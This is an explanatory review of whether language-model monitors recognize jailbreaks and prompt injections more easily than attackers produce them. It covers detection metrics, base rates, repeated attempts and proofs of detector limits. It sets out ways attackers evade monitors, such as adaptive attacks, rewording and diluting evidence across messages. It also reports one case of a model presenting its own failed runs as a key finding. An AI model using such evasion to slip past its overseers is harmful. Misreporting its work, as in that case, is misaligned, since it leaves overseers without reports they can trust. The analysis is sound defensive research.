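# Is recognizing adversarial content easier than producing it for language models?

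## What the question asks and how the answer is measured

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, act on the text they receive, and some people write text to exploit that. Adversarial content is text that a person or model writes to make another person or model do or believe something they would otherwise refuse or reject. For example, a fake notice from a public library might ask a member to "confirm" a password. Developers train their models to resist such text, but the training is imperfect, so many also add a monitor (or detector), a separate model or classifier that reads the main model's inputs, outputs, reasoning or internal activations and flags adversarial content. For example, a small classifier might read every email before an AI office assistant does and hold back the suspicious ones. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) calls a monitor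 synchronous if it checks an action before the system carries it out, and asynchronous if it reviews the action afterward.

A monitor has to read everything, so operators want it to be cheap to run, and it is often much smaller than the model it guards. Many plans for keeping AI systems safe therefore assume that recognizing adversarial content is easier than producing it.

Research on this question often deals with two kinds of attack on models, jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is a prompt a user writes to get help that the model's developer trained it to refuse. For example, a pupil might find a wording that gets a tutoring model to write a graded essay, which it normally refuses to do. A prompt injection is a set of instructions hidden in material the model reads, such as an email, that diverts it from its user's task. For example, a user asks an assistant to summarize the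 morning's mail, one message tells any AI reading it to recommend a certain pizzeria, and the assistant adds that recommendation to the end of the summary. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two by whether the attacker defeats the wishes of the model's designer, as in a jailbreak, or those of the user, as in a prompt injection.

A jailbreak is usually meant to produce content that is objectionable wherever it appears. The pizzeria line, by contrast, would be legitimate if the user had typed it, so a monitor has to determine where the text came from and what the user wanted. The US standards agency NIST (2025) attributes prompt injection to language models receiving data and instructions through a single channel. A monitor built on a language model has the same weakness, and NIST warns that such detectors are open to attack and may fail together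 with the models they watch.

### Two starting intuitions

Checking something is usually easier than making it. Leike (2022), in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, an essay defending OpenAI's research strategy, gives everyday examples: spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and shoppers can compare phones they could never build. Writing a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, takes perhaps 1,000 hours and four reviews of it take about 12 hours in total, yet review committees agree on acceptance or rejection 77% of the time. Leike calls the idea a common theme of scalable oversight, research on using AI to help people supervise AI, in a talk titled *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Another reason to expect it to hold for attacks is that the attacker has to write a text that still works as an attack, while the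 monitor only has to answer yes or no.

Leike also lists exceptions, such as signing your name, which is easier than judging whether a squiggle is your signature. His caveat about inputs designed to deceive applies directly to monitors, because such inputs may be a lot harder to evaluate than ordinary ones, though perhaps still easier to evaluate than to produce.

The opposing intuition is that the attacker has the advantage. The developer trains and deploys the detector first, and the attacker then chooses a text, often with a chance to test it beforehand. The attacker also needs only one success, while the detector has to handle every text anyone might send. This weakens the conference comparison somewhat, because few authors write papers to get a known flaw past a known reviewer, and a conference can tolerate an occasional bad acceptance. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*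 argues that monitoring cannot reliably detect harm.

How much the attacker gains by moving second depends on the kind of attacker tested. Researchers often test defenses with static attacks, a fixed collection of texts that worked on some earlier system. An adaptive attacker revises the attack in response to the defense it faces. Nasr and colleagues also distinguish between attackers who can inspect the model's internals (white-box access), those who see only its outputs and numerical scores, and those who see only the final answer. By default, they assume the attacker has plenty of computing power and, following a nineteenth-century security convention, knows how the system works. The choice of attacker can reverse a result. Their adaptive attacks beat most of 12 published defenses more than 90% of the time, although most of the 12 were originally reported to have attack success rates near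 zero.

### Four meanings of "easier"

The claim that recognition is easier than production can mean at least four things, and each needs its own experiment.

The question can mean whether the same model scores higher at detecting adversarial content than at producing it. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) calls the equivalent difference for ordinary facts a generation-verification gap. For example, a model may confirm that Paris is the capital of France more reliably than it names the capital. Raw scores overstate the model's skill at detection, because guessing gets half of a balanced set of yes-or-no questions right and almost no open questions. Davidson and colleagues therefore subtract the score a model would get by always giving the most common answer.

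"Easier" can mean that a smaller model is enough to detect adversarial content that a larger one writes. Most monitoring plans rely on this being true, either to save money or because the operator has no equally capable model that it trusts.

"Easier" can mean that detection takes less computation. A large model uses less computation to answer "yes" or "no" than to write a page. A linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activations instead of on its text, needs even less. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the products and flags the text if the total passes a threshold. Since the main model has already computed the activations, the probe adds very little computation. But the probe relies on the large model's processing of the text, so the small amount of added computation is no evidence that a small model reading the text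 alone would do as well.

Finally, "easier" can mean that detection still works after the attacker adapts. A small detector that uses little compute could accurately identify last year's attacks and still fail against adapted ones.

Researchers often take evidence for one of these claims as evidence for another. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had three leading models grade their own proofs of competition problems step by step. On nearly all problems, the models graded a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. The researchers inferred that verifiers may not need to be as powerful as the best generators, but this result compares two skills within the same model, not models of different strength. Their benchmark of 29 verifiers suggests otherwise, because the weaker ones marked nearly every step as correct.

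*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) makes a different leap. It starts from a mathematical result that checking certain long logical deductions requires less computation than generating them, and concludes that models may verify well even when they generate poorly. But a task can require little computation in principle without a given model having learned to do it. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) is more careful. It also starts from the idea that checking is easier than generating, but it tests its proposal that evaluators trained on easier problems could guide models on harder ones, with favorable results. All this work concerns ordinary answers that nobody wrote to fool the grader, so it leaves open what happens when the writer adapts to the grader.

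### How to score a monitor

Most monitors give each text a score and flag it if the score is above a threshold the operator picks. The true positive rate, also called recall, is the share of adversarial texts that the monitor flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags. Lowering the threshold flags more adversarial texts but also more harmless ones, so a true positive rate means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold.

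Researchers use AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to compare monitors without choosing a threshold. It equals the chance that the monitor scores a random adversarial item above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A monitor with a high AUROC can still be useless. Suppose that 5% of harmless texts score above every attack and the other 95% score below every attack. The AUROC is 0.95, yet at any threshold that keeps false positives under 5%, the monitor catches no attacks. For this sort of reason, *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) advises evaluating the curve only up to a workable false positive rate.

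The attack success rate is the share of attacks, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker achieves its goal. It usually describes a whole system. It can be well below the monitor's miss rate because an attack that gets past the monitor can still fail if the main model refuses.

The attack success rate also depends on the denominator. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3% of attempts. The rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attackers succeeded at least once against every model, so the success rate counted by model was 100%.

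### When attacks are rare

A hypothetical service handles 1,000,000 exchanges, of which 100 are attacks. Its monitor has a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, which would be a strong result on most benchmarks.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 attacks | 95 | 5 |
| 999,900 harmless exchanges | about 1,000 | about 998,900 |

The monitor catches 95 attacks and raises about 1,000 false alarms, so only about 9% of its flags are real. On a test set where half the examples are attacks, 99.9% of the same monitor's flags would be real at the same threshold. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a paper on prompt-injection detectors, points out that true and false positive rates do not depend on how common attacks are. AUROC doesn't either, but the share of flags that are real depends heavily on how common attacks are.

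The ratio of correct flags to false ones equals the ratio of attacks to harmless items, multiplied by the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate. In the example above, this is 100/999,900 times 950, or roughly 0.095. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), which applies the same reasoning to tools that predict violent reoffending, calculates that when 1 case in 100 is real, a tool must flag real cases at 99 times the rate of others for half its flags to be correct. With 1 attack in 10,000, as in our example, the figure is 9,999. To meet that threshold, a monitor that catches 95% of attacks could raise at most one false alarm in about 10,500 harmless exchanges.

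Stefan Axelsson made this argument about detecting computer intrusions in 2000. Erbacher complained in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) that the field still did not clearly understand how low a false alarm rate must be. One remedy is to check only where attacks are more likely or would do more harm. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) suggests confining some checks to high-value decisions, which raises the proportion of attacks among the items checked.

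An operator may also decide to accept the false alarms. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 stated that the model's safeguard classifiers would continue to block some harmless or borderline uses because its greater hacking ability called for a wider safety margin.

### When attackers try again

Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of getting past the monitor, and the outcome of one attempt doesn't affect the others. The chance that the monitor catches all of 100 attempts is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of getting past it at least once. After 500 attempts, that chance exceeds 99%.

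Real attempts are not independent. Resending an identical text to a detector that always gives it the same score does not improve the chance of success. Targets also differ in difficulty, so the easy ones are breached within a few tries and later attempts are mostly against the hard ones. Results from repeated prompt injections fit this pattern, although they measure successful attacks on a whole system, not misses by a monitor alone. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. Independent attempts at 4.7% would have reached 38% after ten and over 99% after a hundred. VentureBeat reports an even flatter curve for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface without extra safeguards, with success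 rates of 17.8% for a single attempt and 78.6% for 200. Independent attempts would have exceeded 99% by the thirtieth try.

However, an adaptive attacker can learn from each failure, so the fiftieth attempt may be much better than the first. The operator can learn too, because a hundred attempts against a monitor that catches 99% of them produce about 99 warnings. NIST lists banning users and capping the number of queries among the available responses. If the operator closed an account at its first flag, an attacker would have a 1% chance of success per account and would need a steady supply of new accounts. But attacks are rare, which limits how strict an operator can be. If every exchange in the earlier example had come from a different person, the same rule would have shut out about ten innocent users for each attacker.

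## Checking ordinary answers compared with writing them

Knowing how well models judge answers that nobody wrote to fool them helps in assessing how well they catch attacks. Researchers have two general reasons to expect models to check answers better than they write them, one about computation and one about learning.

### Why checking should be easier

Suppose a delivery driver wants a round trip that visits each of 20 towns exactly once using only existing roads. Mathematicians call such a route a Hamiltonian cycle. The driver can check a proposed route quickly by confirming that every town appears once and that the 20 roads between consecutive towns exist. Finding a route can take far longer, because there are about 61 quadrillion possible round trips. Some algorithms avoid trying them all. But if P ≠ NP, a conjecture most computer scientists believe, no algorithm can find a route on every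 map in a time that grows only polynomially, for example as the square or cube of the number of towns.

Davidson and colleagues call generation "provably harder" than checking for many problems of this kind. That is true only if P ≠ NP, and only for the hardest maps. On a map where nearly every pair of towns has a road, almost any order works. An attacker can also look for whichever weakness is easiest to exploit, while the driver has to find a route on the map given.

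The statistical argument is that a boundary between two classes is easier to learn than everything about the classes. Someone who knows only that Spanish uses "ñ" and Portuguese uses "ã" can sort most pages correctly without being able to write a sentence in either language. Davidson and colleagues add that a verdict is a single choice among a few words, while an answer is a sequence where any word can be wrong. If a model gets each of 200 words right 99% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake, only 13% of its answers will be error-free.

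But a boundary that is easy to learn may also be easy to get around. Anyone who wanted to slip a Spanish page past our sorter would avoid the letter "ñ". In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) showed that a classifier can score well above chance by using such shortcuts. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to pick the correct option in multiple-choice tests without seeing the question. It scored 83% on a version of the TruthfulQA test where guessing gets 50%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing gets 10%. In one chemistry question, the correct option was the only one without a unit. Test writers leave such clues by accident, but an attacker who knows about them has a reason to remove them.

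### Recognizing a fact before recalling it

Davidson and colleagues distinguish three kinds of generation-verification gap. In the computational kind, finding an answer takes more computation than checking it, as in the driver's problem. The factual kind is the gap between recalling a name and recognizing it in a list, which psychologists have studied in people for decades. The aesthetic kind is the gap between admiring Shakespeare and writing like him, and it is the hardest to measure because there is no answer key. Adversarial content probably falls under more than one of these. Spotting a fake library notice by its wrong web address mostly depends on facts, but people disagree about when persuasion becomes manipulation.

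West, Lu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *The Generative AI Paradox* that models can be better at producing expert-looking work than at understanding it, because they learn to produce it without needing to understand it. In their tests, models could outdo people at generating text and images but fell short of people on measures of understanding. These tests compared models with people, so they don't show which skill a given model learns first.

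Davidson and colleagues have since tested the order directly. They invented 150 facts, such as that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari, and wrote ten paraphrases of each. They trained eight open models from four families (Gemma, Qwen, Phi and Llama) on the paraphrases. The models had 3 to 14 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. As training went on, they asked each model to name the cure, confirm the right one and reject a wrong one. The training data contained none of these questions.

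Every model learned to verify the invented facts before it could produce them. For a while, a model could verify them well above chance but almost never give the answer itself. More training usually closed this gap, though not for the smallest Phi model. After further training on unrelated facts, the models' ability to produce the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined gradually and leveled off at a higher point, especially in the larger models.

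Verification went less well in the third phase of training, when the researchers replaced the answer in every sentence with a new one. The models switched to producing the new answer but accepted both the old and new answers as correct, because no training sentence stated that the old one was now wrong. An attacker could exploit this kind of mistake. For example, if a library moves to a new web address, a monitor might learn the new address from later training data but still accept the old one. A fraudster who buys the abandoned address may then get a fake notice past the monitor.

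The same pattern appeared in commercial models. OpenAI's GPT 5.4 was right half the time when asked for the final scores of NBA games from around 2013. When shown a proposed score, it accepted correct ones 80% of the time and rejected wrong ones 88% of the time. Given a correct score and a wrong score for the same game, the model will accept only the correct one in 70% of cases and only the wrong one in 2.4%. In the remaining cases, it accepts both or neither.

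The model scored 84% at verifying answers and 50% at producing them, a gap of 34 points. Guessing would score 50% at verifying, so the model gained 34 of the 50 points available above guessing, or 68%. Using this corrected score reduces the gap to 18 points.

Two other results matter when choosing a monitor. Companies often make small models by distillation, training them to imitate a larger one. Distillation made both verification and production worse, and the gap between them widened only because production declined more. The smaller models kept more of their ability to accept true statements than of their ability to reject false ones, which a monitor needs to catch false claims. Letting the models reason for longer did not meaningfully improve overall verification, and it made OpenAI's models more likely to accept both true and false statements.

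Wrong answers are also easier to reject when they are less plausible. Davidson and colleagues note that a model can reject "Banana" as the capital of France far more easily than "London". They tested this with the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly chart of popular songs. Models were less likely to reject a false claim about a song's rank if the song had held that rank in a neighboring week than if the researchers had picked it at random from the top ten. A benchmark may include both obvious and plausible wrong answers, but someone trying to deceive a monitor will look for the most convincing one available.

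### Checking cycles without being able to write them

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, gave a version of the driver's problem to Pythia-1B, a language model with one billion parameters. They were studying reward models, which developers use to score answers when training other models. Each example described a graph (a set of points with links between some of them) and gave one ordering of the points that formed a Hamiltonian cycle and one that did not.

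They trained two kinds of reward model on these examples. The explicit kind has an extra output that gives the score. The implicit kind has no extra output, and its score depends on how much likelier the model has become to write a given answer than it was before training:

score = β × ln(probability after training / probability before training)

Here β is a fixed positive number. The implicit kind is more interesting for our question because it is still an ordinary language model, so the researchers could ask it to write cycles as well as score them.

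The implicit model gave the true cycle the higher score in 99.3% of pairs on graphs outside its training data, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model. But the implicit model could not write a single correct cycle, even for the graphs it was trained on.

Razin and colleagues also proved that this can happen in general. A model can score every correct answer above every incorrect one by at least a margin δ even if its total probability of writing a correct answer grows by no more than a factor of e^(δ/β). If δ/β is 2, that factor is about 7.4. A model that used to write a correct cycle once in a billion attempts could then score all answers by the required margin while still writing a correct one only about seven times in a billion. This is possible because the score depends on how much an answer's probability has changed, so a very unlikely answer can still score well.

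This experiment clearly shows that a model can learn to check answers without learning to produce them, and the model was tiny by current standards. It is weaker evidence about monitors because the accuracy figure comes from comparing two orderings of the same graph, whereas a monitor has to apply one threshold to everything it reads. Scores that rank answers correctly within each graph may not be comparable between graphs. The test set was also fixed, so no opponent could search for a false cycle that scored well.

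Other experiments in the paper suggest that an opponent might succeed. Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward model on a general collection of chat answers, starting from six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They then paraphrased the test answers or translated them into another language. The implicit models were usually less accurate than the explicit ones, which the researchers attribute to their relying more on the particular words in an answer. An attacker can also paraphrase, and how much that helps may depend on a small design choice, such as how the monitor computes its score.

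### When many answers will do

The driver's problem is hard partly because there may be very few correct routes. Chandak and colleagues point out that the difficulty of checking an answer compared with writing one depends on how many answers are acceptable.

If a question has only one correct answer, checking an answer can't be much harder than producing one, because anyone who can produce the correct answer can compare it with the one being checked. This method fails when a question has many correct answers. Two people asked for a good title for a novel will probably write different ones, and the difference doesn't show that either title is bad.

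Producing an answer, meanwhile, gets easier as more answers count as correct. Chandak and colleagues describe a simple procedure: write a random string, test it with a perfect checker, and repeat until one is correct. If S is the set of all possible strings and A is the set of correct ones, this takes |S|/|A| tries on average. That is a trillion tries if one string in a trillion is correct, but only ten if one in ten is. They compare this to throwing darts at a bigger board, which is easier to hit even though it may still be hard to say exactly where its edge is.

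For example, it is easy to draw two graphs with different structures by giving one three links and the other four. Judging whether two large, tangled graphs with equal numbers of links have the same structure can take much more work. But a large set of correct answers does not always make checking hard, because the difficulty depends on how complicated the boundary between correct and incorrect answers is. There are infinitely many odd numbers, and anyone can recognize one by its last digit.

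Many different texts could serve an attacker, who needs only one that gets past the monitor and still works on its target. If a model produces such a text once in every 1,000 drafts, the attacker will need 1,000 drafts on average, which a model can easily write. An improved monitor that lets through half as many of these texts only doubles the number of drafts needed.

The procedure also needs a way to check each draft, and the attacker often has one, since the defended system's response shows whether the draft worked. Query caps and account bans help the defender partly by making this check harder to repeat.

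The monitor has to judge borderline requests. A question about opening a lock without its key might come from an apprentice locksmith, a tenant who is locked out or a burglar, and the wording could be identical in all three cases. The monitor then can't tell them apart from the text, however well it reads. Some attacks are easier to recognize. If an email tells an AI assistant to send its user's passwords to a stranger, almost any competent reader can see the problem once they find the instruction.

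So the computational argument does not carry over directly to attacks. An attack must still work on the target, which helps the monitor because it rules out most of the strings that would get past it. How many strings remain depends on the target and the monitor, and researchers have to measure this by attacking both.

### What the checker can compare against

Chandak and colleagues also measured how much seeing a correct answer helps a checker. They had Qwen2.5-7B answer hard questions from MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and compared several automatic graders with a rule-based program that grades the answers correctly. They report agreement as Scott's π, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

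| Grader | Sees the correct answer? | Scott's π |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3 (671 billion parameters) | No | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek v3 | Yes | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 (1.7 billion parameters) | Yes | 0.97 |

A small model given the correct answer graded far better than a model about 400 times larger that didn't have it. On two harder tests in which people marked the answers, DeepSeek v3 and OpenAI's o4-mini also graded without the correct answer, and more than 80% of their mistakes were wrong answers they approved.

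This gives some support to the hope for small monitors, provided they have something reliable to compare against. In a prompt injection, the user's request can partly serve as that reference. A monitor that knows the user asked for a summary of the morning's mail can check whether recommending a pizzeria is part of that task. A jailbreak offers no such reference, because the user's request is itself the suspect text. Chandak and colleagues did not test graders against answers designed to fool them, and they warn that stronger models might be necessary to catch cheating.

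Without a reference, their results look much less favorable to checking. They gave models each option of a multiple-choice question separately and asked whether it was correct. A model passed a question only if it judged every option correctly. On both MATH and MMLU-Pro, models passed about as many questions this way as they answered correctly with no options, and the smaller models did worse at checking. The strict scoring may explain why this appears to contradict the gap that Davidson and colleagues found. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, and a model that judged each one correctly 95% of the time, with independent mistakes, would pass only about 60% of ten-option questions.

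The strict score is less informative about skill on a single item, but it is arguably closer to what a monitor has to do. A monitor that judges 95% of texts correctly is still likely to make mistakes when it reads a whole inbox.

### Judging one's own work

Operators sometimes ask a model to check its own output, or use a second copy of it as the monitor. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models at OpenAI to write critiques of summaries. The critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, including in deliberately misleading summaries written by other people. Larger models could also use critiques of their own summaries to improve them. However, even the large models seemed able to detect problems that their critiques did not mention.

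More recent results are less encouraging. The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its employees' real work and grades the results by the standard it applies to people. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six leading models met that standard, including the two at the top of Epoch's index of model capabilities, so a model that checked its own work would have had plenty of faults to find. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe a model missing its own mistake in the previous round. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and set their limit on output length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

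Models can also be biased toward their own output. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which more capable models were no less biased toward their own work and were sometimes more so. But Davidson and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models preferred the output of stronger models to their own. Chandak and colleagues saw no sign of self-preference when their graders had a correct answer to compare against, which suggests that the bias is strongest when graders must rely on their own judgment of quality.

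All these studies concern the quality of work, and a model that overrates its own essays might still recognize an attack written by another copy of itself. But the bias is a reason for caution when the attacker may be writing with the same model that the defender uses as a monitor.

Choosing a monitor from another company helps less than it would if the two models' mistakes were independent. Davidson and colleagues compared GPT 5.4 with Google's Gemini 3 Flash on questions about past stock-market prices. Both models were right more than 90% of the time, but they made mistakes on the same questions more than twice as often as expected by chance. If two models each make mistakes on 5% of items, and those mistakes are independent, both will be wrong on 1 item in 400. At twice that rate, both will be wrong on 1 in 200.

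## Mathematical limits on detectors

Experiments test particular monitors, so a better monitor might succeed where those failed. Researchers have also proved limits that hold for every detector of a given kind, though these limits are narrower than they may sound. The proofs are based on the overlap between harmless and adversarial texts, the size of the change an attacker may make to an input, and the computing time available to the detector.

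### When harmless and adversarial texts overlap

Let P be the distribution of harmless texts that a service receives, meaning the probability of each possible text, and let Q be the distribution of adversarial texts. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same set of texts:

TV(P, Q) = max over all sets E of |Q(E) − P(E)|

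The total variation distance (TV) between two distributions of text is 0 if they are identical and 1 if no text can come from both. For example, suppose 65% of scam messages and 35% of ordinary messages contain an exclamation mark, and the messages differ in no other way. Then TV is 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.3.

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, used this distance to study software that tells AI-written text from human writing, but their bound holds for any two distributions. The proof takes two lines:

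1. At a given threshold, a detector flags some set of texts F, so its true positive rate is Q(F) and its false positive rate is P(F).
2. The difference Q(F) − P(F) is at most TV(P, Q), because TV is the largest such difference for any set.

If TV is 0.3 and the operator accepts a false positive rate of 1%, no detector can catch more than 31% of attacks.

The bound also limits AUROC, the area under the curve of true positive rate against false positive rate. That curve cannot rise above a line that starts at a height of TV on the left and climbs at 45 degrees until it reaches 1. The area above this line is a triangle with two sides of length 1 − TV, so AUROC is at most 1 − (1 − TV)²/2, which equals 1/2 + TV − TV²/2. At a TV of 0.3, the limit is 0.755.

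A monitor may fall well short of these limits. In the exclamation mark example, the best it can do is flag every message that contains one, which catches 65% of scams at a false positive rate of 35%. To lower the false positive rate to 1%, it has to flag a random one in 35 of those messages, which catches only 1.9% of scams. Suppose instead that 30% of scams contain a link that never appears in ordinary messages, that 30% of ordinary messages contain an order number that never appears in scams, and that nothing distinguishes the rest. TV is again 0.3, but a monitor can now catch the full 31% of scams that the limit allows at a 1% false positive rate. Operators have to keep false positives low when attacks are rare, so TV alone is a poor guide to how useful a monitor can be.

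The bound restricts detectors only when TV is well below 1. Sadasivan and colleagues calculate that catching 90% of AI-written texts at a 1% false positive rate requires a TV of at least 0.89. Hardly any harmless email tells an AI assistant to send its user's passwords to a stranger, so TV for such attacks is close to 1 and the bound rules out almost nothing. But TV is close to 0 for the lock questions that a locksmith and a burglar might word identically.

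An attacker can also change Q by rewording the text. Sadasivan and colleagues had another model repeatedly reword AI-written news passages, which lowered one detector's true positive rate from 99.3% to 9.7% at a 1% false positive rate. The passages lost only a little quality. That detector looked for a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that the writing model puts into its word choices. The researchers also estimated that larger versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, wrote text with a smaller TV from human writing, but to make the estimate feasible they had to sort all words and word fragments into five groups.

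Someone disguising AI-written text only has to keep its meaning, while a jailbreak or injected instruction also has to work on its target, which limits how closely it can resemble harmless text. The bound doesn't quantify that limit or account for the effort of writing the attack, so a total variation distance of 0.3 could take a minute or a year to achieve.

A recent jailbreak experiment gives some support to the idea that overlap determines detection. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) tested a detector designed to flag prompts from unfamiliar sources, using eleven attack methods excluded from its training. The closer a method's prompts were to the nearest known source, the fewer the detector flagged, with a correlation of 0.98 between distance and detection. However, the researchers measured distance with the detector's own scores, which accounts for part of the correlation.

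### Several texts from the same source

A monitor may see many messages from one account, and slight differences add up across them. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) proved in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that if P and Q differ at all, the total variation distance (TV) between collections of n independent texts approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows. The bound still applies, but it now depends on the TV between whole collections instead of single texts.

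Suppose a monitor now judges each account by how many of its messages contain an exclamation mark, and the rates are still 65% and 35%.

| Messages per account | TV between scam and ordinary accounts |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.53 |
| 25 | 0.88 |
| 101 | over 0.99 |

With 25 messages per account, the monitor can flag accounts that use exclamation marks in at least 15 of them. This catches about 77% of scammers, up from 1.9% with a single message, at a false positive rate just under 1%. Chakraborty and colleagues put the number of texts needed on the order of 1/TV², so halving TV roughly quadruples that number.

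In a test on human and AI-written passages, a simple classifier that counted words had an AUROC of 0.73 when it saw one passage and 0.97 when it saw two from the same source. If the classifier's scores followed bell curves of equal width, adding up the scores of two passages would raise an AUROC of 0.73 only to about 0.81, so something else in the setup probably contributed to the increase.

Similarly, longer texts help because each sentence adds some evidence. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) argues that the original bound is too pessimistic because it leaves out the number of texts and their length.

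Sadasivan and colleagues object that a teacher can't ask a student for several essays just to check who wrote them, and that sentences in a document are rarely independent. Chakraborty and colleagues have a version of their theorem for dependent texts, but it needs more texts the more strongly they depend on each other, because each one adds less information and exact copies add none.

The objection is stronger for adversarial content, because an attacker can decide what else the monitor sees. Suppose a scammer sends 99 ordinary messages for every scam. The account's overall rate of exclamation marks is then 35.3%, compared with 35% for honest accounts. The total variation distance per message has fallen a hundredfold, so the monitor needs about 10,000 times as many messages. A prompt injection may arrive in a single email from an address used only once, or in one sentence of a long, otherwise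 harmless document. In those cases, the monitor may have no repeated evidence to combine.

### Detecting altered inputs and labeling them correctly

Much of what researchers know about attacks on detectors comes from work on images. In that work, an adversarial example is an image that an attacker has altered so that a classifier mislabels it, though a person would barely notice the change. Building classifiers that label these images correctly proved very hard, so some researchers tried to detect the images instead, which seemed easier.

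Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten of these detectors and defeated all ten. They considered attackers who did not know a detector was present, who knew its type and how it was trained, and who knew everything about it. Two detectors caught at least 98% of altered images of handwritten digits when the attacker was unaware of them. They caught none when the attacker had full knowledge, and that attacker only had to make the alterations about 10% larger on average. On color photographs, even with unaware attackers, the same two detectors could catch 70% of altered images only by wrongly flagging 40% of unaltered ones.

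Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved a theorem that gives a reason to expect such failures. It uses a measure of the distance between two inputs, such as how much their pixels differ. A classifier is robust at distance r on an input x if it correctly labels x and every input within r of x. A detector here is a classifier that can also reject an input. It is robust at distance ε on x if it labels x correctly and, for every input within ε of x, either gives that same label or rejects.

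Tramèr proved that anyone with a detector robust at distance ε can turn it into a classifier robust at ε/2. The classifier works as follows:

1. Run the detector on the input. If it gives a label, output that label.
2. If it rejects, search everything within ε/2 of the input for something the detector accepts, and output the label of whatever turns up.
3. If nothing turns up, guess.

Suppose an attacker moves x by at most ε/2 to produce z. Within ε of x, the detector either gives the correct label or rejects, so if it labels z, that label is correct. If it rejects z, the search is sure to find an accepted input within ε/2 of z, because x is one. Any input the search finds is within ε/2 + ε/2 = ε of x, so its label is also correct.

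A coin-sorting machine illustrates the theorem in one dimension. Genuine small coins weigh 10 grams and large ones 20. The machine accepts anything from 9 to 11 grams as small and anything from 19 to 21 as large, and rejects everything else. It is robust at a distance of 8 grams, since a small coin altered by up to 8 grams weighs between 2 and 18 and is never accepted as large. The theorem implies that a classifier robust at 4 grams exists. This classifier searches within 4 grams of a coin's weight for a weight the machine accepts, and uses that weight's label. If someone adds 4 grams to a small coin, the machine rejects it at 14 grams, but the classifier searches from 10 to 18 grams and correctly labels it "small". If someone adds 6 grams, the classifier searches from 12 to 20 grams and wrongly labels the coin "large". The machine still correctly rejects the coin at 16 grams, so detection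 works over a longer distance than classification here.

The converse also holds. Given a classifier robust at ε/2, one can build a detector robust at ε by rejecting any input within ε/2 of another input that the classifier labels differently. The two tasks are equally hard, apart from the computing time needed for the searches and the factor of two, which gives detection a modest advantage.

Tramèr used the theorem to check the published results of 14 detectors. For 12 of them, the reported performance implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. One detector for small color photographs reportedly handled 75% of images correctly at a distance of 2.9. If that were true, a classifier could reach 75% at a distance of 1.45, where the best known classifier managed 30%. Another detector reportedly worked against alterations larger than the average distance between an image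 of one digit and the nearest image of a different digit. With changes that large, an attacker can turn one digit into another.

The developers of these 12 detectors either made a major breakthrough without mentioning it or tested their detectors too weakly. Tramèr thinks the second is more likely, because most of the developers used only fixed attacks, and other researchers later broke several of the detectors. Results with a mathematical guarantee agree closely with the theorem. For example, one classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% at half the distance at which a comparable detector had 37%.

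A possible objection is that the search takes far too long to run, so a surprisingly robust classifier might exist without being practical, and no one would have noticed it. Tramèr doubts this, because the search needs no extra training data, and the evidence suggests that robust classifiers are limited by a lack of data rather than computing time.

The theorem applies much less clearly to text. One could measure distance by the number of words changed, but a jailbreak need not be a slightly altered version of any harmless text. For images, the theorem assumes that the correct label stays the same throughout the region the attacker can reach, but changing one word of a text can change its correct label. For example, a monitor should treat "Do not send the password" and "Do send the password" differently.

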